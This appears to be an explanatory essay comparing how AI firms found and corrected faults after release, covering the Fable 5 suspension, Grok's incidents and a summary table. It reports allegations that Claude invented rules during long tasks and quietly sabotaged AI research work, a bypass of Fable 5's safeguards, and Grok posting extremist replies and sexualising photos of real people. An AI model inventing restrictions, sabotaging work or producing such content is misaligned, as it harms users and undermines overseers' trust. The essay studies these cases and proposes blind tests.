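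The system card also says that, before release, Anthropic found the new model had become worse in some ways at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of its own app, claude.ai, and planned to improve the training of later models. The prompt change was quick, but companies that build products on the API write their own system prompts, so they wouldn't automatically receive the correction.

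### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the release, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for a different reason. On 12 June, it received a US export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

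The government wanted to restrict certain users, the mildest kind of correction on O'Brien and colleagues' list, but the result was a shutdown, the most severe. Anthropic could have kept the models available to US citizens if it had been able to verify users' nationality. The drawback of such checks is that every user would have to prove their nationality to use a chatbot. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect.

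The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

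*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's side of a dispute. Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The statement didn't mention the demonstration code, which appeared in the later account. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt almost all new releases if the same standard applied to every company.

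The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. While the controls were in place, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

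Anthropic had already set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It planned to relax them as it learned to separate good requests from bad ones, but its first major change made them stricter. The company also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. Longer retention makes misuse easier to find but somewhat reduces customers' privacy.

Much of the delay came from disagreement over whether the fault was serious enough to justify a recall. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating such bypasses. Ratings would depend on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. A shared scale could shorten the next disagreement, although the companies writing the first draft would have their own products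 judged by it.

### Allegations of sabotage

In November 2026, some users accused Claude models of deliberately spoiling their work, according to RBC-Ukraine, which relays a TechCrunch report. One start-up founder claimed that Claude tried to sabotage AI research tasks at every stage. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, alleged that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' preferences about skin tone and had intentionally damaged a model for estimating IQ. He published parts of his logs.

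Anthropic denied that it had trained Claude to sabotage anything. Its spokesman, Edwin Arbus, attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution, in which Claude makes up a rule during a long task and then follows it too rigidly. He confirmed that a later version, Fable 5.2, limits some research abilities that could greatly speed up AI development. He called the hidden safeguards of June a mistake in Fable 5's first two days. Anthropic had said in June that it chose to hide them, so the mistake must have been a bad decision rather than a technical fault.

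The confirmed facts are that Anthropic once weakened some answers without telling users, withdrew that practice, and still restricts some AI research. None of this establishes that Claude sabotaged anyone's work in November. Asking Claude doesn't help much either. Drew Breunig, another founder, pointed out that it nearly always apologises after a session that went badly, even if its decision was right.

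A better test would give Claude pairs of equally difficult programming tasks, one described as AI research and the other as something unrelated. Graders who didn't know which was which would then mark the results. Anthropic's earlier concealment makes such tests more necessary, because users can no longer assume they would have received a notice.

### Grok's instructions and images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and users shared the replies widely. In a public apology, xAI blamed an update to the software around the language model. The update, which was active for about 16 hours, had brought back old instructions that told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about causing offence, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok answered extremist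 posts with extremist replies. The company switched off the replies and removed the instructions.

An instruction to match people's tone might seem harmless in a test with ordinary posts, but it became dangerous on a network where strangers could choose the posts and had an audience for the result. The fault could be introduced and repaired quickly because it was in a layer that people can edit in minutes.

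In January 2026, a problem arose because Grok did what users asked. People had used it to turn photographs of real people, including minors, into sexualised images. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and some days later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Only the second measure restricted the capability rather than who could use it. This mattered to the people in the photographs, who were indirect stakeholders, because an image harmed them whether or not its maker had a subscription.

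### Faults and fixes that stay out of view

Each of these cases became public because somebody noticed the problem and could draw attention to it. Flattery is visible in almost any conversation, and an antisemitic post on X has a large audience. If a model gave slightly worse advice to people who write in a minority language, the problem could go unnoticed for years.

Case reports are likely to make detection look faster than it is. Suppose a company's products have 10 conspicuous faults that staff find after 2 days each, and 90 obscure ones that take 100 days each. The public hears about 8 of the conspicuous faults and 2 of the obscure ones. The average time to detection is about 22 days in the published reports, but about 90 days across all 100 faults. Faults that nobody ever finds would raise the true figure further.

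Companies can also correct faults quietly. Goldman recalls that, earlier in 2026, developers complained that unannounced changes had made Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, worse. A quiet fix may work, but other developers can't learn from it, and nobody outside the company can count how often such fixes fail.

A single case also cannot show what would have happened without the change. If OpenAI had waited another month, GPT-4o's flattery might have led some people to make disastrous decisions, or users might have grown tired of it. An absence of attacks after the suspension of Fable 5 would fit equally well with the suspension having prevented them and with Anthropic's view that there was little to prevent.

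For mild faults, a company could test whether a change worked by leaving a small random group of users on the old version for a few weeks. OpenAI could have done this with Luna and compared how often each group corrected the model or repeated a question. It would be wrong to do this with a fault that endangers people, so the evidence will probably remain weakest for the most serious cases.

### The cases compared

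The table sets the cases side by side, using O'Brien and colleagues' categories where one fits. The dates of detection are the least certain.

| Case | Who noticed | What changed | Release, detection and correction | Kind of correction | What the change cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Some testers before release; then users and staff | System prompt, then weights | Released 24–25 April 2025; clear by 27 April; prompt edited that night; rollback 28–29 April | Rollback, mentioned only in passing | The update's other improvements |
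| o4-mini's content flags | Automatic monitoring | The model version | Rolled back in June 2025, less than a week after release | Rollback | The intended change to answer length |
| GPT-4o's removal | Users who missed it | Choice of models | Removed and restored in August 2025; retired 13 February 2026 | Restored for paying users only; later withdrawn from ChatGPT | Continuity for users attached to it |
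| GPT-5.2's thinking time | Not reported | A setting | Shortened 10 January 2026; restored 4 February | None fits | Nothing reported |
| GPT-6 Luna's long, flattering answers | Not reported | The model version | Reached free users from 8 October 2026; updated 29 October | None fits | More factual errors and lower health scores |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | Researchers and developers who read the system card | Safeguards around the model | Released 9 June 2026; objections within hours; reversal announced 10 June | Capability restriction, made visible | More false positives |
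| Fable 5's bypass | Researchers at Amazon | Access, then a filter | Released 9 June 2026; suspended 12 June; restored 1 July | Shutdown, then capability restriction | About 18 days without the model; more harmless requests blocked |
| Grok's extremist posts | Users of X | Instructions | Update active for about 16 hours, until 8 July 2025 | Temporary shutdown of replies | Replies unavailable for a time |
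| Grok's sexualised images | Users and the people pictured | Access, then a filter | Restricted in two steps in January 2026 | User restriction, then capability restriction | Free users lost image generation on X |
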